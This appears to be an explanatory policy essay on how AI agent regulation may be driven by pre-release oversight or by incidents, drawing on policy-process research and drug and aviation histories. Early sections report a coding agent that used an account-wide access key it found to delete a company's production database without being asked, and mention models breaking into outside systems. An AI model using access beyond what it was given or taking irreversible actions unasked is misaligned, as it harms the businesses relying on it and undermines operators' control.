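# Pre-deployment oversight and post-incident response as drivers of AI agent regulation

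## What is the choice between oversight before deployment and response after an incident?

Governments can examine a risky technology before anyone uses it, as the United States does with new medicines, or act after it has done harm, through investigations, lawsuits, fines and new laws. Most regulated industries are subject to some of both. Legislators are now deciding how to combine the two for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little human direction. It is uncertain what will prompt them to finish, but it could be a serious failure or evidence that researchers and companies gather before one happens.

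### What an AI agent is and how it fails

An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a browser or code, and needs little human direction, whereas a chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one. Definitions differ on borderline cases. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) surveyed 30 widely used products and counted a system as an agent only if it met four conditions: it works with little supervision, it pursues a broad goal by splitting it into smaller ones, it can change things in the outside world, and it copes with vague instructions across related tasks. The thresholds were modest. A system met the second condition if it could reliably make three tool calls unaided, starting from a general instruction. It met the third if it had permission to alter things on a computer and was free to choose its tools.

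In April 2026, for example, a coding agent deleted the working database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car-rental businesses. The agent, Cursor, was running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and doing a routine task when it ran into a mismatch in login credentials. On the user's machine it found an access key to the whole account at Railway, the firm hosting the data, and used it to send Railway a command to delete the database. Railway's system carried out the command in nine seconds. According to the founder, whose account Farrant (2026) reported in *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds*, there was no request for confirmation first. Rental businesses lost access to customer records and bookings for more than 30 hours, until Railway recovered the data. Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* and agrees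 that nobody had told the agent to delete anything.

If a chatbot had recommended the same deletion, an engineer would have had to type the command and might well have balked. Staufer and colleagues observe that chatbots mostly cause harm when a person acts on their output, whereas agents can cause it directly. Agents also move faster than people, according to Abdelwahab, and after a mistake they tend to keep going where a person would stop and ask for help. Built-in controls do not always make up for this. Five of the 30 agents in the index did not let users easily step in once a task had begun, and the researchers found no documented way to stop four of them.

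It is also hard to say whose failure it was. Anthropic trained the model, another company built Cursor around it, PocketOS used it and Railway held the data. The car-rental firms that lost their bookings had dealt only with PocketOS. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) calls this a "many-hands problem", in which knowledge and control are spread across several firms and none of them sees the whole risk. The European Union's AI Act divides duties among those who make models, those who build systems on them and those who deploy the systems, but the makers of the outside tools that agents use often fall into none of these categories.

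At PocketOS, Railway was responsible for part of the missing safeguard. Customers who deleted data through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but the route the agent took had no undo option. Testing the Claude model alone would have been unlikely to reveal this gap. Flaws in the models themselves can also spread, because nearly all the agents in the index rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, and a flaw in one family can affect many products at once. However, this concentration also leaves evaluators with fewer models to examine.

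### What each kind of control consists of

Pre-deployment oversight means testing, auditing, disclosure or approval of an AI system before its release or use. It relies on evaluations, which are structured tests of what a system can do or how it behaves. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, has voluntary agreements with major developers to run such tests before release. The tests cover national security risks, with a focus on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). In an audit, an outsider checks the developer's own tests and safeguards. Disclosure makes the results, or the developer's safety plans, public. Developers could disclose much more than they do. Staufer and colleagues found that the developers of 25 of the 30 agents they studied published no results from internal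 safety testing, and for 23 they found no information about testing by third parties.

Approval is the strongest form of oversight before deployment, because a product stays off the market until a regulator agrees to it. The EU has a weaker measure for the most capable general-purpose models, a voluntary code of practice that their developers can sign. Signatories make the first judgement of a model's risk themselves and undertake to restrict or withhold the model if they find the risk unacceptable.

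Post-incident response includes reporting a failure to the authorities, investigating its cause, holding someone liable for the harm, enforcing existing law and passing new law. At a Senate hearing on September 30, 2026, covered in Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm argued that state tort law, the ordinary law of compensation for injury, could already serve as a basis for claims over AI. He also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, under which a victim need not prove that the developer was careless. Enforcement includes fines, forced withdrawal of a product and prosecution, but existing law fits agents badly. Ohm pointed out that hacking statutes can require proof of intent and that their drafters had human perpetrators in mind. Companies also make repairs without legislation. Within days of the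 PocketOS deletion, Railway extended its 48-hour undo period to the route the agent had used.

Neither category is sharply defined. A company may use a model internally for months before selling it, so "before deployment" may not refer to a single date. For this reason, Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the testing organisation Apollo Research, asked the same hearing for mandatory evaluations during development and internal use. An agent can also become more dangerous after release without any change to the model, because its owner connects it to a bank account. Liability applies after harm but can change conduct before it, since a firm that expects to pay for a reckless design has a reason to test the design first. The strength of that reason depends on whether the firm expects to be caught and whether it could afford the damages.

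### What causes a rule and what the rule does

The distinction between a rule's *driver* and its *instrument* matters more for predicting what legislators will do. The driver is what causes legislators or officials to make the rule. The instrument is what the rule does, and whether it applies before or after harm. Failures can drive rules, and so can advance evidence, which is evidence about a risk that is available before the serious harm happens. Either driver can lead to rules that apply before harm or rules that apply after it.

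| Driver | Instrument that applies before harm | Instrument that applies after harm |
|---|---|---|
| A failure | US drug approval: the maker must satisfy a regulator before selling | The Hawley-Murphy bill: civil and criminal liability for hacking by AI agents |
| Advance evidence | Executive Order 14409: voluntary government access to new models before release | Part of California's SB 53: a duty to report critical safety incidents |

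American drug law began requiring review before sale after a poisonous medicine killed about a hundred people in 1937. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, proposed the bill described in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) after AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems. California passed SB 53, which covers the largest AI developers, in 2025, before any such disaster.

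The executive order is the least certain entry in the table. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) refers to "new national security considerations" but cites no particular evidence, so the attribution rests on press reports. CIO Dive connected the order with alarm among officials and security experts over the ability of models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, then still private, to find weaknesses in software. The order is also a weak instrument, because participation is voluntary for developers and it expressly creates no licensing requirement. The table sorts individual provisions, and the order does not belong wholly in one column because another section directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

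The prediction that AI regulation will come "after the fact" can mean two things, and much confusion in the debate comes from conflating them. One is that legislators won't act until there is a disaster, which is a claim about politics. The other is that the law will provide for punishment and compensation after harm but won't require checks before release, which is a claim about legal design. Either can easily be true without the other. For example, a catastrophe could lead to a licensing system stricter than any current proposal, while worrying test results in a year without a disaster could lead to nothing more than a duty to report accidents.

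Everyone at the September hearing was responding to the same break-ins, but they favoured different instruments. Hawley argued for liability, comparing an agent to any other product that a manufacturer might make recklessly, while the Democrats concentrated on mandatory safety standards and reviews. One of those Democrats, Richard Blumenthal, promoted a separate bill that would have the Department of Energy set up a programme to test advanced AI. Hawley also wrote that bill, so he supports both kinds of instrument, although the debate treats oversight before deployment and response after an incident as alternatives.

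### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that technologies tend to be easiest to regulate when their effects are least understood. Early on, nobody knows the effects well enough to say what to change. By the time the effects are plain, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge's example was the motor car. An early British royal commission thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

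Pre-deployment oversight faces the first half of this dilemma. In *Preparing for AI Agent Governance*, the non-profit Partnership on AI says that too little is yet known about how people will use agents or what effects will follow. Agents are especially hard to assess in advance because their behaviour depends so heavily on where they work. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run a small office vending machine. In the first trial the agent found suitable drinks and suppliers, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. After Anthropic improved the model and the supervision, the results in its own offices were much better. The same system then went to the *Wall Street Journal*, where it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation. An official who had seen only the second office trial would have had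 sound evidence about how the agent performed in Anthropic's offices, but not about how it would perform at the newspaper. Gardhouse and colleagues therefore doubt that the AI Act should rely so heavily on reports that companies file before a product reaches the market, since a report can be accurate when it is filed and still miss what matters later.

Post-incident response becomes harder as organisations come to depend on agents. In a mid-2025 McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies, cited by Staufer and colleagues, 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. Experiments are easy to abandon, but if agents come to handle payrolls and hospital bookings, a government that learns of a serious defect will find it much harder to order them shut down.

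Software is easier to change than a road network, as Railway's quick repair suggests. But Railway was fixing its own product, at little cost, and everyone could see the fault. A defect in how a widely used model pursues its goals might have no such fix, and businesses that depend on the model would have strong reasons to resist its withdrawal.

Because forecasts of a technology's effects are so often wrong, Collingridge advised governments to favour decisions that remain easy to correct, not always to move early. Gradual release fits that advice, and so does a duty to report incidents while they are still small.

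### Three views of what will drive the rules

One view is that rules come only after disaster, because legislators gain little from confronting a powerful industry over a harm that nobody has yet suffered. But people who work on regulation doubt that the worst events produce the most law. *AI risks are here* (Bracy, 2026) reports that the privacy specialist Simon MacDougall, speaking on a panel at an AI governance conference in Dublin, said the biggest event does not always bring new regulation. Timing, public pressure, media reaction and the way shocks combine all matter.

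A second view is that evidence can be enough to make a government act before there are any victims. That evidence could be a test result or a capability demonstration, which shows what a system can do without causing serious harm. This is a prediction about what governments will respond to, whereas Partnership on AI recommends that evidence come first. It wants policymakers to learn from sandboxes and testbeds, where companies try out new systems under a regulator's supervision, before writing prescriptive rules. Someone could agree with that recommendation and still expect Congress to act only after a catastrophe.

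The third view is that a serious incident makes legislators willing to act, but earlier preparation determines what they enact. They have little time to devise a policy, so they use the tests, draft bills and expert bodies that already exist. If this is right, evidence that changes no votes this year may still determine what a law requires after the next serious incident.

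## How does a failure turn into a law, and how often does it?

Most research on this question starts from John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a book about why the American federal government takes up some problems and ignores others. Kingdon described three streams of activity that run through government largely independently. The problem stream contains the issues competing for officials' attention. The policy stream contains proposals that civil servants, academics and campaigners have worked out, sometimes long before there was demand for them. The politics stream consists of the party balance, the demands of interest groups and the national mood as elected officials perceive it. Change becomes possible during what Kingdon called a policy window, a short period when a pressing problem, a workable proposal and favourable politics coincide.

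Most policy windows close before anyone uses them, often because another problem takes over the news. While officials are still paying attention, someone has to persuade them that a proposal addresses the problem they are worried about. Kingdon called these people policy entrepreneurs, and *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* (DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis) describes them as people who put a lot of time, energy and resources into changing the agenda. Their proposal usually has to be ready before the window opens.

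Kingdon designed the framework to explain how issues reach the agenda, and researchers only later extended it to the decisions that follow. An issue can top the agenda for months without leading to a law. In Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), a policy counts as adopted only once a government has chosen it from competing ideas and formally made it public policy.

### Why some failures reach the agenda

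Officials learn about many problems from indicators, such as accident statistics, or from reviews of existing programmes. Kingdon thought that these often fail to attract attention without a push from a crisis or disaster, which he called a focusing event. *After Disaster*, by the political scientist Thomas Birkland (1997), defines the term more strictly. The event must be sudden and relatively rare, and it must do harm or reveal possible future harm. The harm must be concentrated on a place or a community of interest, and the public and policymakers must learn of the event at almost the same time. A near miss can meet this definition because the event does not have to cause actual harm.

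Birkland called these *potential* focusing events because nobody can tell in advance how much attention one will attract. Many attract little lasting attention. In *During Disaster*, DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) review the research and report that many disasters fail to set off the mobilisation that changes an agenda, and that single events tend not to open policy windows. Windows open more often after repeated experience of the same problem, including in neighbouring places.

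Whether a failure leads to a law depends heavily on the kind of harm. Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and concluded that the highly visible damage from the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill moved Congress in a way that the intangible effects of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident did not. Nuclear power was also a more polarised subject before its accident. Sudden disasters are easier for officials to respond to, according to DeLeo and colleagues, because officials can present them as unforeseeable and blame chance instead of their own neglect. This is harder to do when warnings have been published.

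Organised groups then compete over what the event means. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that some groups try to expand the issue after an event while others try to contain it, and that the outcome depends on how the groups in that field are organised. An oil company can describe a spill as one captain's mistake, while an environmental group describes it as proof that tankers are unsafe. If the company's description prevails, a legislature has little to do. Groups that have prepared have an advantage. In comments reported by UCLA Anderson Review, the business scholar Christopher Poliquin expected American gun-control campaigners to achieve more after future shootings than they had in the past, because they had become better organised and had specific policies ready.

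### Attention and bills come quickly

In *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts?* (2007), the economist Matthew Kahn measured how Congress responded to five disasters: the discovery of toxic waste under homes at Love Canal, New York, in 1978, the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the gas leak at Bhopal, India, in 1984, the explosion at Chernobyl in 1986 and the Exxon Valdez spill. Congressional hearings on the relevant subject rose sharply after each disaster, then fell quickly. Witnesses and members mentioned Three Mile Island in 52 hearings of the 96th Congress (1979–1980), but in only three of the 100th (1987–1988). Newspaper coverage faded sooner, with the number of *New York Times* articles about a disaster dropping to zero within three years.

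Legislators introduce bills on subjects that are getting attention, and the best measurements of this come from American gun policy. *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2019; published in the *Journal of Public Economics* in 2020) covers all 20,409 firearm bills introduced in the 50 state legislatures from 1990 to 2014, of which 3,199 became law. It compares each state before and after a mass shooting with the other states over the same years. The comparison works because the timing of mass shootings is close to random. Of the 32 economic, demographic and policy variables tested, only unemployment predicted them.

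A mass shooting led to 15% more firearm bills in the state where it happened during the following year, or about 2.4 extra bills in an average state. Each additional death raised the number by a further 2.3%. The effect disappeared in a check that assigned imaginary shootings to states at random.

Mass shootings accounted for about 0.13% of gun deaths over the period, but by a rough estimate, each of those deaths led to as many bills as about 125 deaths in ordinary gun homicides. Publicity probably explains part of the difference, since each extra hour of gun coverage on the national evening news was associated with 13% more bills. But deadlier shootings receive more coverage, so Luca and colleagues could not fully separate its effect from that of the number of deaths. If technology legislation follows the same pattern, AI agents that do steady, scattered damage to thousands of small firms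 will prompt far fewer bills than one agent that does the same total damage in an afternoon.

### Legislators mostly vote as they did before

Kahn tested the common assumption that a disaster changes some legislators' minds, using votes in the House of Representatives. The League of Conservation Voters, an environmental campaign group, publishes an annual scorecard of the votes it considers most important and notes which side was pro-environment. Kahn took 380 of these votes, cast between 1973 and 2002, and identified 15 that came soon after one of the five disasters and concerned the same subject. He then compared each member's votes on those 15 with the same member's votes on other environmental bills in the same year. This removed the effect of the member's general outlook and of anything else that shifted environmental votes across the whole year.

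Members were 5.4 percentage points less likely to take the pro-environment side on the 15 disaster bills, the opposite of what we would expect if disasters had persuaded them. They were also 2.1 points more likely to miss the vote; the average absence rate was 9.8%. Kahn suspected that some opponents of stricter rules stayed away to avoid voting against them while the public was watching.

Kahn attributes the 5.4 points more to changes in the bills than to changes in the members. He argues that after a disaster, committed environmentalists saw an opportunity and proposed more ambitious bills than usual, which were harder for moderate colleagues to support. He could not measure how strict each bill was, so he used the sponsor's voting record as a stand-in. On average, sponsors of disaster bills had voted pro-environment 72.7% of the time, compared with 56.9% for sponsors of ordinary environmental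 bills.

Sponsors' names were available for 225 of the bills, all from before 1999. Over that shorter period, members were 3.3 points less likely to vote for the environment on disaster bills. When Kahn controlled for the sponsor's record, the gap shrank to 0.7 points, too small to distinguish from chance. The sponsor therefore explains most of the apparent backlash. On a bill from a typical sponsor, members voted about as they would have without the disaster.

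The results varied widely around the average. Members were 15.1 points more likely to take the pro-environment side on Love Canal bills than on other environmental bills of the same year, but 27 points less likely to do so on Chernobyl bills. Liberals tended to become more favourable after disasters and conservatives less so, and Kahn concluded from this that the events polarised Congress. Votes were also strongly linked to campaign money. A member who took nothing from corporations was 5.7 points more likely to support a disaster bill than other environmental bills, and every ten-point rise in the corporate share of a member's contributions was associated with a 7.5-point drop in that likelihood.

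The House also voted on nearly the same question before and after the two nuclear accidents. In 1975 it rejected a proposal to remove the $560 million limit on the industry's liability for a nuclear accident, and in 1987 it voted on whether to raise the limit. Of the 129 members who took part both times, 25 supported removing the limit in 1975 but opposed raising it in 1987, while only five moved in the other direction. Because the proposals were not identical, some of those 25 may have objected to the details. Still, there is little sign here that the accidents made members want the industry to pay more.

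Kahn's results rest on only 15 votes, and the scorecard omits most near-unanimous votes. After Three Mile Island, for example, the House voted 350 to 10 to spend another $5 million on training nuclear plant inspectors, and the League left that vote off the scorecard. Some of the clearest effects of a disaster may be modest measures that pass easily, and Kahn's method cannot detect them.

A much larger study of gun votes reached a similar result. Chen and Kappelman (2025), in *Are Politicians Responsive to Mass Shootings?*, used voting records from 2011 to 2022 to estimate where 14,585 state legislators stood on gun policy each year. On average, positions did not change among the 90 legislators whose districts had suffered one of 53 mass shootings. The estimate ruled out an average shift larger than about a fifth of a standard deviation, a measure of how much legislators differ from one another.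 The result was the same for Democrats, Republicans and the deadliest shootings.

Chen and Kappelman also interviewed five California legislators from affected districts, who said they were more responsive than the voting data show legislators to be. They also described strong pressures, and one Republican claimed that party leaders had threatened to make any public comment on gun control very expensive at the next election, though the researchers could not confirm this. In a later summary, Kappelman and Chen give a simpler reason why some legislators don't change how they vote after a shooting. A Democrat who already votes for every gun-control bill cannot vote for more of them.

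### Who holds power decides which laws pass

A failure can lead to a law even if it barely changes how legislators vote, because it can change what comes up for a vote. A majority may have wanted a measure for years without finding the time or occasion to pass it. After the failure, its leaders have both, but the measure they choose may not be the one the victims' supporters want.

Luca and colleagues hired people who did not know the purpose of the study to read summaries of the 3,199 gun laws and judge whether each one tightened or loosened restrictions. In states where Republicans controlled the legislature, the number of laws that loosened restrictions roughly doubled in the year after a mass shooting. The researchers found no significant change in either direction under Democratic legislatures, and no significant overall effect on laws that tightened restrictions.

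Republican legislators generally defended the laws that loosened gun restrictions as a response to the violence. After a gunman killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida, in 2018, the state passed a law allowing teachers to carry guns at school. One supporter argued that armed staff would deter attackers. Poliquin later wrote that both parties treat a mass shooting as an opportunity to propose bills that fit what they already believe about the causes of violence.

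The finding about tighter laws is weaker than the finding about bills. The two people who read each summary disagreed so often that this part of the analysis could include only 37% of the laws, which made the estimates imprecise. The exception was shootings that killed ten or more people, which led to more laws tightening gun control under both parties. That result comes from only 11 cases, but it leaves open the possibility that a terrible enough event has effects that lesser ones do not.

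These studies show fairly clearly that failures reliably produce attention and bills, but produce laws much less reliably. The direction of those laws depends on who is in power when the failure happens. Nobody has established what share of serious failures lead to a law, partly because researchers tend to study famous disasters and overlook failures that led to nothing. In the gun data, fewer than one in six bills became law. The number of new gun laws of all kinds rose by about 9% after a mass shooting, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change.

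Even when a disaster leads to a law, the law may not fix the problem. DeLeo and colleagues caution that many such laws only give more money to existing programmes, with no inquiry into why those programmes failed. The programmes that followed Kahn's five disasters also differed enormously in size, and their size did not follow the number of deaths. Love Canal led to Superfund, a federal scheme for cleaning up abandoned waste sites, which had cost about $30 billion by 2000. Bhopal, which killed over 2,000 people, led to a public register of factories' toxic emissions. In 2004 the office running the register had $6.6 million of the Environmental Protection Agency's $8.37 billion budget.

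### How the Exxon Valdez ended a deadlock

People who believe that failures lead to laws often cite the Exxon Valdez oil spill. Congress had wanted a national system for deciding who pays when a tanker spills oil, but the House and Senate had been unable to agree on one since 1975. One long-running dispute was whether a federal law should override stricter state liability laws. Kahn quotes a *Congressional Quarterly* report that some frustrated supporters had predicted it would take a catastrophic spill to break the stalemate.

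On March 24, 1989, the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground on a reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled nearly 11 million gallons of oil. For the next three years, the *New York Times* ran about 308 more articles a year mentioning oil spills than would be expected from the quantity of oil spilled. In November 1989, the House voted on eight separate questions about oil-spill legislation in a single day. Most of the votes were close, but the final bill passed 375 to 5. The Senate had passed its own version, and the text the two chambers agreed on became law in August 1990 as the Oil Pollution Act. The act set rules that apply before a spill, requiring new tankers to have double hulls, and rules that apply after one, making the owner or operator responsible for the costs of containment and cleanup and for the resulting damages. It also left the states free to keep their own liability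 laws.

All of Kingdon's streams are clearly present in this case. The spill was a problem that anyone could see on television. The proposals had existed for fourteen years, and some members and staff in both chambers knew them in detail. The politics changed because it had become embarrassing for the oil industry and its allies to keep blocking a bill. Birkland credits public outrage with ending the deadlock.

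The Exxon Valdez spill made members of Congress who already accepted the idea of an oil-spill law stop holding out for their preferred version. It did not need to win over opponents of such a law, because almost everybody was willing to pass some bill, as the final vote shows. The Exxon Valdez votes still show the second-largest fall in pro-environment voting in Kahn's sample, after Chernobyl's, but his scorecard mostly recorded contested questions, where environmentalists were trying to make the bill stricter.

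That is easier than creating a majority where none exists, and it may be what focusing events do best. It would also explain why far deadlier events have done so little for gun control, where the parties disagree about the goal itself. One case is weak evidence for this, especially a case that became famous because it succeeded. But the comparison over time is unusually good, because substantially the same proposal had failed repeatedly without a disaster and then passed within seventeen months of one.

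### How far this applies to technology

Guns are probably a poor guide to AI in one respect, because legislators' positions on guns are more fixed. Kappelman and Chen attribute their result to the unusual politics of firearms, which have become a test of party loyalty, and they note that legislators do change their behaviour after natural disasters, economic shocks and crime waves. Positions on AI agents are less settled, and the Hawley-Murphy bill, for instance, has sponsors from both parties. A failure may therefore change more votes on AI than on guns, since legislators who have not yet committed to a position can be persuaded more easily.

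Legislators may also learn more from a failure when the technology is new. State legislators already know that guns can kill many people quickly, so they learn little about the danger from another shooting. Few may know that an agent can find and use a forgotten access key, as the one at PocketOS did. Love Canal, the disaster that moved votes furthest in the pro-environment direction, is more like the agent case. It drew attention to abandoned chemical waste, which later surveys suggested might be present at more than 100,000 sites.

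The harm agents have done so far is not very visible. A deleted database or a stolen password leaves nothing to film, and the people affected may be scattered across several countries. On Birkland's account, such incidents are closer to Three Mile Island than to the Exxon Valdez, and even a costly one might receive little attention outside the industry. A failure that stopped a hospital or a power grid would be more visible because it would affect a definite group of people who would all notice at once.

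Several smaller incidents in quick succession might have a similar effect. DeLeo and colleagues see no sharp distinction between a focusing event and rapidly worsening indicators. The 2009 swine flu pandemic and the 2014 Ebola epidemic developed over months, but cases accumulated so fast that they dominated the agenda much as a sudden disaster would. AI agent failures could accumulate at least as fast, because many products rely on the same few models.

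All the voting evidence comes from American legislatures, where a determined minority has many ways to stop a bill. A parliamentary government with a secure majority can pass a law within weeks of a failure. The studies also leave out most of what regulators and presidents do. A US president can issue an executive order without waiting for the next legislative session, when the public may have lost interest.

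Kahn's explanation for the different sizes of the programmes may apply to AI agents better than his voting results do. He argues that regulators' work grows least after a disaster when there are few companies to supervise, as with nuclear power, or when the threat of fines can make existing companies more careful. Superfund grew large because there were many sites and the companies responsible had often abandoned them. Frontier developers are few, rich and easy to find, so a failure traced to one of their models could lead to strict rules that a small office can enforce. If the fault lay in how thousands of businesses connect agents to their bank accounts and customer records, enforcing the same rules would take a far larger agency.

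## What happened when failure came first?

The Exxon Valdez spill ended a deadlock in Congress over a bill that most members already wanted in some form. Drug regulation, aviation and nuclear power also have well-known disasters, and their histories are detailed enough to show what people knew beforehand, who wrote the rule that followed and what it failed to cover. Driverless taxis are a more recent case and the closest precedent for AI agents, because they too act without a person approving each step.

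### Elixir Sulfanilamide and the 1938 drug law

By 1933, officials at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) knew that the drug law of 1906 was too weak. It let them seize medicines that were adulterated or misleadingly labelled, but a company could sell a new medicine without checking whether it was poisonous. The officials assembled an exhibition of harmful or useless products, which a journalist named the "Chamber of Horrors". A prominent exhibit was Banbar, an extract of horsetail weed that would kill a diabetic who took it instead of insulin.

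In the spring of 1933, a small group made up mostly of FDA officials and government lawyers drafted a new food and drug law. Cavers, one of three outside advisers, describes the work in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*. Senator Royal Copeland, a physician, introduced the bill on June 12 and later admitted he had not read all of it. Over the next four years, the affected industries weakened and delayed it. Apple growers objected to the government's power to set binding limits on pesticide residues. The bill died in 1936 because the House wanted the Federal Trade Commission to police drug advertising and the Senate wanted the FDA to have at least part of the job.

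In June 1937, a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported demand for a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a new and very effective treatment for streptococcal infections. The company's chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze. The company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, and Massengill shipped it around the country as Elixir Sulfanilamide. It killed more than 100 people, many of them children with sore throats. According to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), medical journals had already reported that the solvent was toxic, and a few simple animal tests would have revealed the danger. Inspectors recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. The FDA could seize the product only because an "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol and this one had none, which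 made it misbranded, whereas selling it as a "solution" would have been legal.

President Roosevelt signed the new law on June 25, 1938, less than nine months after the first reports of deaths. An FDA history says that public outcry both reshaped the drug provisions and propelled the bill through Congress. Cavers's account supports the first claim but casts some doubt on the second. The Senate had already passed a version in March 1937, months before anyone died, and Cavers thought there had seldom been reason to doubt that some law would pass. The public also seems to have paid the bill little attention. The *New York Times* put it on the front page only once in five years, and that was because of a disturbance in the Senate galleries. However, the bill had failed in two successive Congresses, so even if some law was likely to pass eventually, the outcry may have hastened it.

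The safety review before sale that made the law famous was not in the bill pending before the disaster. Cavers believed the disaster might well have happened even if an earlier version of the bill had been law, because the FDA would have had firmer grounds for seizing the poison but no chance to examine it before it was sold. The drafters had kept to the FDA's existing role of catching violations after the event, and Cavers judged that a full licensing system would have been politically impossible. Within weeks of the deaths, Copeland introduced a separate bill that barred the sale of a new drug until the government had found it safe. Congress then added a similar House version to the main bill.

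Most of the law came from earlier preparation, but its strongest provision was a response to the disaster. This qualifies Kingdon's idea that a proposal must be ready before a policy window opens. A new clause can be written in weeks if there is already a bill to attach it to and people who know how the agency works.

The law also had a large gap. A company's application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA intervened, and companies could still give experimental drugs to patients with almost no supervision.

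### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

A West German company began selling thalidomide as a sedative in the late 1950s, and doctors in many countries also gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. An American firm, William S. Merrell, applied to sell it in the United States in September 1960. The FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a new medical officer, who found the clinical evidence too thin and refused to approve the drug despite heavy pressure from the company. In November 1961 the German paediatrician Widukind Lenz publicly linked the drug to severe malformations in newborns. More than 10,000 babies worldwide had birth defects attributed to thalidomide.

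The United States had 17 known cases of thalidomide birth defects, so the review that Congress had created in 1938 worked fairly well. Those cases occurred because the review didn't stop companies from giving doctors a drug for trials before it was approved. *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* reports that the company seeking approval gave more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors for what it called clinical trials. About 20,000 patients took them, including at least 207 pregnant women.

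The law that followed began as an effort to lower drug prices. FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations* recounts that Senator Estes Kefauver opened hearings on drug costs and patents in 1959, and that they turned up other problems with how companies tested and sold medicines. His original bill lacked enough support in the Senate and was losing momentum when he told the press about thalidomide in July 1962. Congress passed a revised version that October, without most of the measures meant to increase price competition, according to *Orphans in the Market*, a history of policy on drugs for rare diseases. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and had to wait for FDA approval. Patients in trials had to give informed consent, with some exceptions.

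The best-known requirement, proof that a drug works, had little to do with the thalidomide disaster, since thalidomide was an effective sedative. But it addressed a real problem. The FDA later concluded that about a third of the new drugs approved between 1938 and 1962 were ineffective. The drawback was that the number of new drugs approved fell from an average of 46.2 a year to 15.7 in the following decade, and some of the missing drugs would presumably have helped people.

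*Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* calls the drug rules of 1938 and 1962 "crisis-driven regulatory panic". It argues that they made animal testing the standard, although thalidomide does not cause birth defects in rats and mice, the usual laboratory animals. This is a serious objection to the tests regulators chose, but it is less persuasive against the rules on clinical trials, because closer supervision could have kept thalidomide, which was unapproved, away from at least some of the pregnant women who took it.

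### The Grand Canyon collision and the 737 MAX

On June 30, 1956, a TWA airliner and a United airliner left Los Angeles three minutes apart. About ninety minutes later they collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board. They were in uncontrolled airspace, where pilots had to look out for other aircraft themselves. A controller in Salt Lake City had position reports showing that both planes were at 21,000 feet and expected to cross the same line at the same minute, but had no duty to warn them.

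The United States had 65 midair collisions between 1950 and 1955, as air traffic outgrew the control system. In February 1956, four months before the Grand Canyon accident, President Eisenhower appointed Edward Curtis, a Kodak executive, to plan a better system. Curtis recommended an independent aviation agency in May 1957. Congress set up a temporary board that summer, then did little more until the spring of 1958, when two collisions between airliners and military jets killed 61 people within a month. Senator Mike Monroney introduced a bill to create the agency the day after the second collision, and Eisenhower signed the Federal Aviation Act on August 23.

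The delay was therefore nearly 26 months from the Grand Canyon collision, or three months from the last one. The act usually appears in histories as a response to the Grand Canyon alone, but the sequence fits better with the finding of DeLeo and colleagues that policy windows tend to open after repeated experience of a problem. The act did not immediately give controllers better equipment. In December 1960 two airliners under the new agency's control collided over New York, killing 134 people. Until 1996 the agency also had a legal duty to promote aviation as well as regulate it.

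By the time Boeing developed the 737 MAX, manufacturers had needed government approval for new airliners for decades. But the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing's employees do most of the checking on its behalf. It had long delegated such work because it had too few engineers to examine every part of every aircraft. On October 5, 2018, a new law encouraged it to delegate more. Twenty-four days later, a 737 MAX belonging to Lion Air crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people, and on March 10, 2019, another crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157.

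In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because one faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. House investigators later found that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation in a 2012 simulator session and judged the result "catastrophic". After the Lion Air crash, FAA staff estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA reminded pilots of an emergency procedure and let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

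Congress passed a reform of aircraft certification in December 2020, 21 months after the second crash. Members and staff of the House and Senate committees that oversee aviation wrote it after an 18-month House investigation. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about systems critical to safety. The FAA still delegates work to company employees, but it now has a say over which ones act on its behalf. The law concentrated on how regulators approve designs, but the next serious failure was in assembly. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because bolts meant to hold it were missing.

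The Boeing 737 MAX suggests that approval before release may not be enough to make AI agents safe. The plane had been through one of the most demanding approval systems in any industry, but the regulator depended on Boeing to understand the product. A government office that had to approve frontier AI models would probably depend on their developers in the same way, at least at first.

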